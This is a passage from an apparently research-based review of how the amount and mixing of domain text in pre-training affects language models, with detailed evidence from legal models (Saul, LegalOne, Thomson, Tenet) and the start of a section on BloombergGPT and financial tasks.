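The same equation works for continued pre-training. The team trained a small model further on its original corpus mixed with Python code, and the fitted curve correctly predicted how much code they could include before the model got worse at the original text. A developer adding court judgments to a general model also has to decide how much to include.

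Ai2's method for Olmo 3 is a more careful version of this procedure. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026) tested the method's main design choices one by one. Rankings of mixtures based on models with 30 million parameters nearly matched those based on billion-parameter models, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. For models with only a million parameters, the correlation was 0.73. The method needed about three trial runs for each domain. With enough runs, an equation adapted from Ye's predicted results best, but other equations did better with fewer runs. This may be why earlier papers each recommended a different one.

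*Olmix* reports that the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best when used to train billion-parameter models. Moving it part of the way back towards the natural proportions of the data gave better results. This is a general risk of the approach, because the predictions contain errors and a search for the lowest predicted loss tends to select mixtures whose loss is underestimated.

*Olmix* also limits how often a run may repeat a source. Loosening this limit raised the share of web pages about software development and lowered the share about literature. Literature had a larger share under the tighter limit mostly because the more useful pages had run out. The share of law in a corpus could also depend on how much other useful text was available, so even a published percentage wouldn't show that the developer had found legal text useful.

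### When small experiments mislead

Some methods choose a mixture on a small model and apply it directly to a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey by Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), explains that these methods assume the ranking of mixtures stays about the same as the model grows. This assumption is often wrong, and Ye and colleagues avoid it by extrapolating each mixture's results separately, because earlier studies had found that rankings change with model size and training length.

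A major reason a short trial can misjudge the best share of domain text is that a longer run repeats a scarce source more often. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of contracts and wants them to make up 10% of the training mixture. Each contract appears once in a trial of 1 billion tokens, but 16 times in the real run of 16 billion. Earlier work found that up to about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that further passes help less. The trial therefore overstates how well a 10% share will work in the real run.

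In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy that shrinks the collection of scarce text, such as contracts, in proportion to the training run. A trial with a sixteenth of the tokens uses a sixteenth of the collection, so the number of repeats stays the same. They mixed about 117 million tokens of good Wikipedia articles with web pages and looked for the mixture that gave the lowest loss on held-out Wikipedia text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, an ordinary trial at a sixteenth of the full length missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points, while a trial with matched repeats missed it by 10. For biomedical abstracts, the errors were 70 and 15 points, respectively.

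For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the matched trial was the worse of the two. Ordinary trials at several lengths can also show the trend, and two of them came within 9 points of the best mixture for the 1.17-billion-parameter model. Four ordinary trials came within about 1 point, closer than four matched trials, but used 94% as many tokens as the full run. The main advantage of matching is that one short trial gives a usable answer.

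The percentage of legal text reported in a developer's documentation means little without the size of the legal collection it came from. A share of 5% could be a huge archive of judgments used once in training, or a small set of contracts repeated thirty times.

### Why the amount of other text matters

The fitted equations describe how loss changes but don't explain why. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) proposes that the cause is a model's limited capacity. The paper assumes that each domain consists of many skills, some common and some rare. All domains share the common ones, such as grammar and simple logic, while the rare ones mostly belong to a single domain. In law, a rare skill might be knowing the time limit for one unusual kind of claim. A model can learn only so many skills, so learning more rare skills from law leaves less capacity for rare skills from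 programming or medicine.

Their equation for the loss on domain $i$ has two parts that depend on the mixture:

$$L_i \approx c_i\, x_i^{-b_i} + A_i (D h_i)^{-a_i} + E_i$$

Here $x_i$ is how far the model gets through the domain's skills, ordered from most common to rarest. It depends on the model's size and on the shares of every domain, because the domains compete. $D$ is the total number of training tokens and $h_i$ is the domain's share, so $D h_i$ is the number of domain tokens the model is trained on. Training on more of them reduces the error in the skills the model does learn. $E_i$ is the loss that remains.

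A small percentage of domain text can still be a large amount. One per cent of a 10-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, more than three times the 30 billion tokens of legal text used to turn Mistral into Saul. A general model could easily have been trained on more legal text than a model marketed as a legal specialist.

Dai and Zheng tested their equation on 64 models, each with a billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of 17 domains. It predicted losses on unseen mixtures with an average relative error of 1.53%, against 6.99% for the exponential law. The absolute errors were closer, at 0.034 and 0.059. The law from *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, which combines model size, training tokens and mixture in one equation, had an error of 2.21%. Dai and Zheng's account also predicts that the best training mixture can differ from the mixture of tasks a developer cares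 about, with extra weight for domains that are harder to learn.

When different kinds of text compete for a model's capacity, the model can fail to learn almost all the facts in one of them, a harsher effect than a gradual rise in loss. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed web pages with biographies of 320,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. After training on 32 billion tokens, models with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of these facts when biographies made up 25% of the mixture or less. Recall began to climb once their share passed about 30%. Longer training barely helped at lower shares. At 20%, a model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

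Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem, in which a model has to fit what it learns into limited capacity. Below the threshold, a small model reduces its total loss more by using that capacity for web text, so almost none goes to the biographies. Larger models have lower thresholds, so a small trial model may not help predict what a large one will learn from the same share of text.

This seems to contradict the exponential law, on which the first few per cent of domain text help most. Scoring can't explain the disagreement, because the jump also appeared in the loss. A likely reason is that the invented facts were all equally common. In real legal text, some rules appear on thousands of pages and others on only one, so a model would pass many separate thresholds as the share of law rose, and the average could look smooth. The 30% figure comes from tiny models and shouldn't be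 applied to a commercial one.

The experiments also showed that the frequency of each fact matters as well as the overall share. The models memorised more in total when trained on only a random part of the biographies, so that each one recurred more often. Adding short restatements of the facts helped too. A model could therefore learn quite different amounts of law from two corpora that contain equal amounts of it, and it may have learned a famous limitation period well but nothing about an obscure one from the same statute book.

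### From lower loss to correct answers

Most of this work predicts loss, while a buyer cares about correct answers. Dai and Zheng acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to predict accuracy from loss.

Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the correct answer, B, a probability of 30% and a wrong answer, C, a probability of 45%. Training on more legal text raises B's probability to 40% and lowers C's to 42%. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model still picks C and scores nothing. Moving two more percentage points from C to B would earn the full mark. As loss gradually falls, accuracy can therefore stay the same for a while and then jump suddenly.

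*BiMix* (2024), which proposes a rival to Ye's mixing law, reports that a billion-parameter model trained on the mixture chosen by Ye's method reduced its loss faster than one trained on the default mixture, but did only about as well on downstream tasks. The mixture chosen by BiMix's own law improved both, so faster loss reduction can come with better downstream performance. However, the comparison may be biased because the paper promotes a competing method.

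Some text is also easier to predict, so a model trained on it has a lower training loss without being any better. *Olmix* and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* both deal with this by measuring how well a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, in bits per byte. The second study then fits another curve for each test to predict accuracy from bits per byte. Bits per byte on correct answers is a closer proxy for performance than loss on judgments or filings, but a developer has to choose the tests first.

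The study also measured accuracy directly. The team trained models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens of web pages chosen to resemble a benchmark's practice questions, changing only the benchmark. Some of the results, in per cent correct, were:

| Pages chosen to resemble | TriviaQA (recall of facts) | MMLU (academic subjects) | HellaSwag (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 42.2 | 50.4 |
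| MMLU | 25.3 | 53.0 | 50.8 |
| HellaSwag | 15.6 | 28.7 | 61.5 |
| All ten benchmarks | 40.4 | 48.9 | 59.9 |

Factual recall depends heavily on the training text. The same model, trained on the same number of tokens, answered either 16% or 49% of the TriviaQA questions, depending on which web pages the tokens came from. Common-sense performance varied much less. This fits the earlier expectation that legal text matters most for recalling rules.

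Copied test questions don't seem to explain the gains, since removing passages that overlapped with the tests changed the average score by only 0.2 points. Training on the test task could still explain part of them. In a longer run, pages chosen for all ten benchmarks gave the best average on those ten but only 44.2% on 39 other tests, compared with 46.4% for pages chosen to resemble those 39.

The best share of the text to keep also grew with scale, from the top 3% when training used $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to an estimated 30% at $10^{23}$. Strict selection therefore helped small models more than large ones. If this trend continues, experiments on small models will exaggerate how much a very large model gains from concentrating on one field.

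### Continued training on Brazilian professional text

*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of domain text for professional exams. The team started with 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages. They had a stronger model rate a sample of the pages from 0 to 5 for legal, medical and accounting content, then trained classifiers on these ratings to sort the rest. This produced three collections of 8.4 billion tokens each. The legal collection is the cleanest because it includes only pages that scored above 3. Medical and accounting pages were scarcer, so the team had to accept scores as low as 1.4 for medicine and 1.0 for accounting, and many of these pages probably had little to do with either profession.

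They then continued the pre-training of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one copy on the unfiltered pages and one on each of the three professional collections, making 16 models in all. They trained every copy on 58.7 billion tokens, or one pass over the unfiltered pages and seven over a professional collection. They tested the models on the Brazilian bar exam, an exam for doctors who qualified abroad and the accountants' proficiency exam, all from 2023 and 2024.

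The specialised copy did better than the general copy on its profession's exam in all three fields and at all four sizes. In law, the advantage stayed about the same as the models grew, although the team had expected it to shrink because larger models have room for both kinds of knowledge. The largest legal model was also the quickest to benefit. The 14-billion-parameter legal copy reached its best result after 12.6 billion tokens, while the general copy needed 4.3 times as many. At 1.5 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.6.

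Malaquias Junior and colleagues also tested the models on recent Brazilian exams in other subjects, to check whether the classifiers had simply picked out better-written pages. If they had, the legal copies should have done better on these exams too. Instead, the general copies did better, although the legal copies had been ahead on law. This is stronger evidence than the subtraction in the previous section, because a general advantage in text quality can't reverse the ranking on its own.

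The experiment's design limits what it shows about accuracy. The team measured the perplexity of the correct option's letter instead of counting correct answers. Perplexity can improve while the exam score stays the same, as in the invented question about B and C. The team also chose each model's best checkpoint by its result on the exam, which makes every model look better and could help some more than others. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, so its training data may have included some of the exams, but the copies share that advantage, so it can't explain the gap between them.

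The general copies also trained on legal text, which made up about 14% of the unfiltered pages. The largest general copy reached its best result after about 54 billion tokens, roughly 8 billion of them legal, while the legal copy trained on 12.6 billion legal tokens. The experiment therefore compares a higher concentration of legal text with a lower one, and probably understates the difference between training with legal text and training without it. However, Qwen's original corpus probably contains less Brazilian law in Portuguese than American law in English, so the same training might help less on an American bar exam.

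### Mixing in domain text from the start

Malaquias Junior and colleagues added domain text to finished models. DatologyAI tested whether it is better to include such text in the original pre-training. Its three domains were chemistry, music in symbolic notation and mathematical proofs, not law or finance. The company sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in finding that the choice of pre-training text matters.

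The team pre-trained billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of general text, replacing 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of it with text from one domain. Each domain collection had about 300 million tokens, so the 5% mix repeated it about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same domain collection, including the models pre-trained without it, until the loss on held-out domain text stopped falling. For comparison, they also trained a model three times as large on general text only.

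| Effect of including domain text from the start | Music | Proofs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in final loss on the domain | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Factor by which it cut the pre-training needed for the same loss | 1.75 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Share of the gap to the larger model that it closed | 81% | 133% | 23% |

The small model with early domain text did better on proofs than the larger model without it. With 2% domain text, some of the small reductions in loss corresponded to accuracy gains of up to 6 percentage points on a mathematics test and up to 4 on music theory. These are the largest gains across several training lengths, and each model's score is from its best fine-tuning run.

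The control models were also trained on the domain text, but only during fine-tuning, so the table shows the benefit of introducing it earlier, not the total benefit of including it. Early exposure helped mainly by reducing overfitting. A model trained repeatedly on a small collection alone soon starts to memorise its exact wording. Mixing in general text slows this down, and a model already trained on domain text needs less fine-tuning, so it also forgets less of everything else. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning stage gave only part of this benefit.

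DatologyAI concludes that early domain text helps most when the domain is far from ordinary web pages. The comparison of the three domains is weak evidence for this. Five statistical measures of distance gave conflicting results about which domain was closest to the web, and the only measure that put all three in the right order was the control model's own loss after fine-tuning, which is itself part of the result to be explained. A separate experiment on translation from English to Japanese is more convincing. When the team reduced ordinary Japanese in the general text from 10% to 0.1%, the benefit of including translated sentences from the start rose from about 2% to about 5%.

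Including a small music collection, of 3 million or 30 million tokens, throughout a long run could make the final model worse, because the run repeated it too often. Adding the 30-million-token collection near the end worked better. The best share for the full collection fell from 10% in runs shorter than 30 billion tokens to 2% in runs longer than 240 billion.

Much legal and financial writing is ordinary prose that is common on the web, so the gain from adding more of it early may be closer to chemistry's 0.8% than to music's 2.0%. The gain should be larger for text that a general corpus barely contains, such as the law of a small country in its own language or a bank's internal credit files, provided there is enough of it that the model doesn't train on the same pages hundreds of times.

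## Legal tasks: models with and without extra legal training

Early researchers expected models to gain a lot from training on legal text because it differs so much from ordinary prose, but they measured only small gains. In *When Does Pretraining Help?*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2021) suspected that the tests were too easy. They built a harder one, CaseHOLD, from more than 53,000 passages in which an American judge cites an earlier case. Each question removes the judge's summary of what the earlier case decided, known as its holding, and the model has to pick the right holding from five options.

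Zheng and colleagues compared versions of BERT, a small model that learns by filling in blanked-out words and labels text but doesn't write it. One version was trained on about 3.5 million American court decisions, while a control had extra training on general text instead. On CaseHOLD, the legal version scored 7.2 F1 points higher than the control. Its gain was much smaller at spotting sentences that overrule an earlier decision, which ordinary BERT already did almost perfectly. The researchers concluded that legal pre-training helps most when a task is hard and its language resembles that of the legal corpus.

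### Small models trained on court opinions

BERT's original corpus was tiny by current standards, so legal text may have helped it only because so much of that text was new. Stammbach (2026), in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models*, tested this with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type that learned from 2 trillion tokens, about 500 times as many as BERT. He trained two sizes of it further on 8.3 million US court opinions and fine-tuned the results on four tasks. The first row gives F1, the second accuracy, and the last two how often the right passage was among the first ten results:

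| Task | Base model | Base model plus opinions | Large model | Large model plus opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting Supreme Court opinions by topic | 65.3 | 67.5 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| CaseHOLD | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.9 | 78.6 |
| Finding the passage a judge went on to cite | 70.6 | 71.5 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| Finding the rule behind a bar exam question | 2.6 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 11.8 |

Legal training raised all eight scores, though the large model's gain in sorting opinions could be due to chance. Most of the gains were one or two points, and using the larger general model helped at least as much on the first three tasks. The exception was the bar exam task, where legal training doubled the success rate, but even the best model missed the right rule almost nine times in ten.

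Unlike Zheng and colleagues, Stammbach had no control model given extra training on general text, so extra training of any kind might explain some of the gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the large model became better at completing sentences with American legal terms but worse with terms from the European Court of Human Rights. The model seems to have learned American law in particular from the opinions.

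Legal training also helped more when the models could read less of each document. With the usual limit of 8,192 tokens, it raised the base model's score for sorting opinions by 2.2 points. With a limit of 512 tokens, the gain was 4.7 points, from 56.8 to 61.5. The large model gained 0.7 points with the longer limit and 4.0 with the shorter one. Knowledge of typical opinions seems to make up for missing text, and a model that can read the whole opinion needs that knowledge less.

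Stammbach also trained models from scratch on only the opinions. The base version matched ordinary ModernBERT on CaseHOLD, scoring 74.9, although its corpus was more than a hundred times smaller. It did worse at sorting opinions, scoring 63.4. A small amount of legal text can replace a much larger amount of general text for a narrow legal task, but the best results on CaseHOLD came from using both.

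### Matched models and labelled examples

For models that generate text, the cleanest legal comparison is still between Saul-7B and its base model, Mistral-7B. On EURO-5K, which tests whether models can identify duties to report to an authority, Saul's F1 was only 0.003 higher than Mistral's. Koniaris and colleagues drew the test's 5,253 sentences from 136 EU acts and included some that were deliberately confusing. For example, a duty to notify the European Commission of national rules counts as a reporting duty, but a duty to manage risks in the water supply doesn't.

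Legal training led Saul to label more sentences as reporting duties than Mistral did, but didn't make it better at telling them apart from other duties. Of the 263 reporting duties in the test set, Saul found 239 and Mistral 230, but Saul also raised 48 false alarms to Mistral's 38. The team fine-tuned each model only once, so even this difference may be noise.

The results of *EURO-5K* don't support its summary's claim that legal pre-training clearly helps when fine-tuning can change only a small part of the model. Legal-BERT, an older model trained on legal text, beat ordinary BERT by 1.8 points when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters (88.3 against 86.5). With LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, the gap was again 1.8 points (79.1 against 77.3). Neither gap was statistically significant. Both are close to what Stammbach measured with less noise, so legal pre-training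 may well add a point or two here, but five training runs were too few to confirm it.

The evidence that Saul leads when labelled examples are scarce is stronger. The general Llama-3.1-8B needed more than a thousand examples before it did the task at all well.

In the earlier *Lawma* paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 260 legal classification tasks, such as identifying which side won an appeal. The tasks came from databases that legal scholars had coded by hand. With no extra legal pre-training, the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 on almost all of them, usually by more than ten points. For many tasks, a few hundred labelled examples were enough. A high score on legal classification is therefore weak evidence that a model's pre-training corpus contained a lot of legal text.

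### Legal text that barely changed the score

A model can also train on a lot of legal text and improve very little. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) started with a Taiwanese chat model based on Llama 3 8B and trained it on 107 billion tokens, more than three times as many as Saul. About half the tokens came from Taiwanese law and another 41 billion from German law, which has influenced Taiwan's legal system. They then fine-tuned the model on general and legal instructions.

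The test had 662 questions from Taiwan's bar and judicial exams, each with four options, so guessing would get 25% right. The original chat model got 24.9%, and the two main versions of the legal model got 25.4% and 28.6%. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had none of this training, got 38.8%.

The model probably learned some law from the 107 billion tokens but couldn't use it to choose the right letter. Another model in the study, Mistral Nemo, also began near chance, at 27.2%, and rose to 37.8% after the team fine-tuned it on legal tasks without any further pre-training. Chen, Lian and colleagues cite earlier findings that continued pre-training can improve results after fine-tuning while making a model worse at responding to prompts. Fine-tuning, however, lowered Mistral Nemo's grade for exam essays from 74.3 to 62.0.

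A Korean study suggests that general text can help a legal model, but it didn't control for the amount of training text. In *LEGALMIDM*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training an 11.5-billion-parameter Korean model on either legal text alone or legal text and Korean web pages. The model trained on both did better on most legal tasks, but it trained on three times as much text, because the web pages added 1.57 billion tokens to the 0.77 billion tokens of legal text. The web pages may have preserved skills that legal work needs, or the model may have benefited from more Korean text of any kind.

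The finished LegalMidm's results also show how much a score can depend on familiarity with the task. Its drafts of legal complaints overlapped far more with the reference answers than did those of Gemma 2 27B, a general model (67.7 against 51.6 on a measure of shared wording). Yet when GPT-4o rated the quality of the drafts, Gemma scored slightly higher (7.54 against 7.42). Jang and colleagues had taken the test examples from the same collections as the training examples, so LegalMidm had been trained on the expected wording. Its multiple-choice accuracy also varied, and was 56% or 64% depending on whether its training answers included the text of the statute.

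### A legal model at three sizes

LegalOne, a family of Chinese legal models, offers a more informative comparison because its developers tested several stages of training at three sizes. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LegalOne*, started from Qwen3 base models. Their mid-training used about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal, including judgments, statutes, textbooks and AI-written explanations of legal sources. They followed this with fine-tuning on worked legal reasoning and then reinforcement learning. These are the scores on JEC-QA, a set of questions from China's legal qualification exam:

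| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 26.3 | 46.0 | 52.6 |
| Mid-training, then fine-tuning | 39.8 | 53.8 | 56.4 |
| Both, then reinforcement learning | 41.2 | 55.7 | 62.4 |

Mid-training added 13.5 points to the smallest model but only 3.8 to the largest. On LexEval, a broader set of Chinese legal tests, the gain also shrank, from 12.3 points to 4.6. This differs from the Brazilian exam experiment, where the advantage of legal text stayed about the same as models grew. However, the Brazilian team trained its control on an equal amount of mostly general text, while LegalOne's control skipped mid-training. Some of LegalOne's gain may therefore come from additional training of any kind, which small models may need more.

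The mathematics scores support this suspicion. Mid-training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Math500, a set of competition problems, from 33.4% to 61.0%, and learning Chinese law can hardly explain that gain. The 8-billion-parameter model is a better guide because its general scores did not all rise. It gained 5.0 points on Math500 but lost 0.3 on school mathematics and 4.2 on C-Eval, a Chinese test of many subjects. Its gain of about four points in law is therefore probably closer to what the legal text contributed. Even that figure may be too high, since the last phase of mid-training also included all the fine-tuning data.

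The reinforcement learning also used legal text. In its first stage, the model was given the name or number of a provision and rewarded for reproducing the wording. Later stages covered choosing the provisions that apply to a set of facts, analysing cases, predicting judgments and drafting documents. Developers can therefore train a model to memorise statutes after pre-training, so accurate recall of statutes doesn't prove that the pre-training corpus contained a lot of legal text.

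LegalOne also did well against much larger general models. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 649 open-ended questions about Chinese law, using 12,337 marking criteria written by legal experts. Some of its authors also built LegalOne. The 8-billion-parameter LegalOne earned 65.1% of the available credit, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (62.2%) and GPT-5.2 (56.4%) but ten points behind the leader, Kimi K2.6. On the 117 hardest questions it scored 36.7%, below GPT-5.2. The comparison doesn't include Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, so it can't show how much of the score came from LegalOne's legal training.

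The other legal models in the test did very badly, with Saul-7B scoring 5.7% and a 54-billion-parameter model from the same family scoring 9.0%. Both are older and were built mainly for law outside China and in other languages, so their scores are weak evidence of their ability in English. The scores do suggest that training on one country's law doesn't produce legal skill that works everywhere.

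### Where Thomson Reuters used legal text

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, has tried all these kinds of training on much larger models. *Thomson*, by Chen, Parker and colleagues, describes how the company built two models in 2026 from open-weight Qwen models with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters, using legal text at several stages of training.

The continued pre-training stage used 200 billion tokens. About a third came from the company's own documents, including case law, statutes, contracts, regulatory filings, legal guidance and decades of news. Another third came from AI-written versions of those documents, such as a court opinion about prisoners' transfers rewritten as a lesson with headings, questions and answers. The rest was general text. Because the new training had damaged older skills, the team then merged the resulting model with the pre-stage model by taking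 a weighted average of their parameters.

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, used legal documents again. Software first wrote questions that could be answered from a given document. The model answered without seeing the document, while an AI critic that could see it gave hints. A judge then used the document to decide which answers were better. The first round of this training raised scores by 5.6% on legal summarisation and 1.9% on LegalBench, relative to the scores before it. Finally, the models were trained on long research tasks through further preference training and reinforcement learning.

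Chen, Parker and colleagues tested whether continued pre-training helped. They varied its length (from 20 to 200 billion tokens), the learning rate (how far each step changes the parameters) and the weights used in merging. After the same amount of post-training, the best merged versions scored higher than a version without continued pre-training on both professional and general tests. Intensive training followed by cautious merging worked best, while gentler training without merging was no better than skipping continued pre-training.

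This is good evidence that the additional pre-training as a whole can help. It doesn't isolate the effect of legal text, because the control had no additional pre-training and a third of the 200 billion tokens were general text. The results are also averages over groups of tests, so they don't show which legal skills improved. Picking the best of many combinations probably makes the benefit look larger than it is.

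The benchmark scores are more revealing because they include Snowdon, a version of each Qwen model that Thomson Reuters and Imperial College London altered to change its political values:

| Legal test | Qwen, 397B | Snowdon, large | Thomson, large | Qwen, 35B | Snowdon, small | Thomson, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | 78.8 | 82.8 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 | 79.9 |
| Contract understanding | 68.4 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 63.7 | 64.8 | 67.3 |
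| Legal reasoning | 66.5 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 68.2 |
| Document processing | 74.1 | 71.2 | 79.7 | 74.7 | 71.2 | 78.8 |
| Questions from users | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.2 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 90.2 |
| Long research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.0 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 73.4 |

The scores on Harvey's benchmark are far higher than those on Vals AI's leaderboard, probably because Harvey's benchmark counts the criteria a model met rather than the tasks it completed.

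Snowdon scored 82.8 on LegalBench without continued pre-training, so the large model's rise from 78.8 to 82.3 may not be due to the legal text it was trained on. Snowdon's developers first edited the parameters directly to weaken a pattern of internal activity associated with slanted answers on sensitive topics. They then used preference training on pairs of answers, some written by experts and some by AI models. Law was one of eleven general subjects in the experts' pairs, so Snowdon had some legal post-training, but nothing comparable to Thomson's legal corpus.

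A gain of this size on LegalBench therefore doesn't require more pre-training on law. The small models' results also support this conclusion, since Thomson's LegalBench score is slightly below the original Qwen model's. Preference training may have brought the answers closer to the format the test expects, though nobody has checked this.

Chen, Parker and colleagues describe Thomson as starting from a realigned model like Snowdon, so the gap between the two models' scores roughly measures the effect of everything done after realignment. For the large model, the gap is close to zero on LegalBench and contracts, 2.4 points on legal reasoning, 8.5 on document processing and 29.4 on Harvey's benchmark. Part of the 29.4-point gap is a recovery, because Snowdon had fallen well below the original Qwen model on that benchmark.

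Thomson's post-training targeted the skills that improved most. In one test with news questions, the original large Qwen model had search tools but wrote its first answer without searching 81.4% of the time, and those answers typically cited seven invented web addresses. After the first round of preference training, Thomson answered without searching only 14% of the time. Learning to search would improve a model's research reports even if its legal knowledge stayed the same.

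General models can also match the results of this training on some tests without undergoing it. Gemma 4 31B is slightly smaller than the small Thomson model but scored higher on LegalBench (83.1), contract understanding (73.2) and legal reasoning (71.9). It scored only 34.2 on Harvey's benchmark. A firm that mainly classifies clauses might gain more from choosing a different general model than from 200 billion tokens of extra training.

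Thomson Reuters owns a great deal of private legal text, so it has a commercial reason to find that such text is valuable. The data-curation company DatologyAI helped write the account of continued pre-training. Thomson Reuters reports that legal experts preferred its Thomson system to five rival systems in 54% to 64% of blind comparisons on legal questions. However, Thomson could search the company's legal databases while its rivals had only the web, so the result can't show whether pre-training helped.

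### Better legal agents without more pre-training

Harvey's Tenet differs in that its developers describe no continued pre-training. Reinforcement learning on about 1,750 simulated client matters almost doubled the number of held-out tasks that its base model, Kimi K3, completed. Harvey trained only LoRA parameters added to the model. Another model graded each piece of work against about 50 criteria, and the reward favoured concise drafts.

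The company says that Tenet kept its strong scores on LegalBench and on two sets of contract questions, and concludes that agent skills can improve without changing what a model knows about textbook law. This fits the small change in Tenet's PRBench score and the Thomson results, where agent scores rose far more than LegalBench scores in the later stages.

The gain was smaller on a separate set of contract assignments for agents. Harvey reports an improvement of two percentage points on that set's 50 held-out tasks, which amounts to one additional task.

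Harvey also tested such training on the review of a target company before a merger, which can involve reading up to 80 million tokens of documents. It gave GLM-5.2 software for handing parts of this reading to other copies of a model, and GLM-5.2 met 46.1% of the criteria. Fine-tuning on successful examples raised this to 60.1%, mostly because the model began to delegate more of the work, which is a project management skill rather than knowledge of law.

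Harvey sells legal software built on other companies' models, so it benefits if post-training is enough. It also wrote the main benchmark and trained on tasks with the same structure. Still, its interests are nearly the opposite of Thomson Reuters', and both companies' figures show large gains in agent work with little change on LegalBench. That agreement is more convincing than either company's report alone.

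### Which legal skills need legal text

Remembering the law of a particular place is the skill that most clearly depends on domain text. On LexEval's memory tasks, the finished LegalOne models beat Qwen's own post-trained models by 21.3, 14.3 and 13.1 points, from the smallest size to the largest. They led by only 4.1, 4.3 and 8.3 points in drafting and other writing. The practice in reciting statutes must account for some of the lead in memory, but that practice was also training on legal text.

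The scores for each marking criterion in *LEXRUBRIC* show a similar imbalance. LegalOne earned 61.7% of the credit for legal accuracy, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60.6%) and Qwen3.5-397B (59.5%). For completeness, which includes covering the relevant facts, procedures and risks, it earned 59.2%, compared with 69.7% for Claude and 65.0% for Qwen. LegalOne, which has 8 billion parameters, had learned Chinese legal rules about as well as models many times its size, but its answers left out more of what a client needed to know.

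Gains in legal reasoning are harder to explain. At the two larger sizes, LegalOne's lead in logical inference was as large as its lead in memory, but that result reflects all its training, including worked examples and reinforcement learning. Snowdon already had 4.3 of the 6.7 points that the large Thomson model gained in legal reasoning. Legal text may help a model reason about law, but none of these experiments separates its effect from that of practice in reasoning.

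Legal pre-training also seems to help models find a relevant authority, at least small models, as the bar exam task showed. It adds little when the text is already in the prompt. In the recent experiments, it improved scores for sorting opinions, choosing holdings and spotting reporting duties by 2.2 points or less, except when a short reading limit cut off much of an opinion. A few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples often helped more. How well a model works through a folder of documents depends mostly on post-training and the software around the model.

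The small gains from continued pre-training show that a model's strength in contracts or agent tasks is poor evidence of whether its training data contained an unusual amount of legal text. Continued pre-training measures only the value of adding more legal text, so the gains leave open whether a general model could do legal work without any.

The benefit may be larger for documents that no general corpus could contain. Harvey and a partner company trained Qwen3.8-27B on a simulated law firm's files, partly by building the information into its parameters and partly by having it write a million tokens of notes. The trained model met over 15% more of the criteria when searching for precedents and used 58% fewer tokens than the original model, which had to reread the same files for every question.

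## Financial tasks: models with and without extra financial training

Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, ran the largest early test of whether pre-training on financial text explains a model's strength in finance. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that the company trained from scratch on 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion tokens of general text. Most of the financial text came from websites with financial content. Company filings made up only 2% of the whole corpus, or 14.5 billion tokens, and Bloomberg's own journalism and analysis made up less than 1%.

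### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Wu and colleagues compared their model with three general models of the time, GPT-NeoX, OPT and BLOOM. A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, ran two OpenAI models on the same kinds of test and set the results beside Bloomberg's published scores. OpenAI had announced no financial corpus for either. All scores are out of 100:

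| Test | Best of the three older general models | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences from financial news | 50 | 51 | 79 | 86 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or asset | 53 | 75 | 78 | 88 |
| Facts in headlines about gold | 79 | 82 | 75 | 86 |
| Names in financial agreements | 61 | 61 | 52 | 57 |
| Calculations from earnings reports (ConvFinQA) | 36 | 43 | 60 | 76 |

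BloombergGPT was well ahead of the older models on one kind of sentiment analysis and on calculation, and about level on the rest. Even the clear leads are hard to attribute to financial text, because Bloomberg did not train an otherwise identical model on other text, and the older models differed in other ways. BLOOM's training used more than twice as much computation as BloombergGPT's, but only a third of its data was in English. GPT-NeoX's training used a third as much computation as BloombergGPT's.

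The gains looked far larger on Bloomberg's internal tests. When judging whether news would raise or lower investors' confidence in a company, BloombergGPT scored 80 and the best rival scored 21. Random guessing among three labels would normally score above 30, so the rivals were probably misapplying Bloomberg's labels. Their low scores therefore may not mean that they failed to understand the news.

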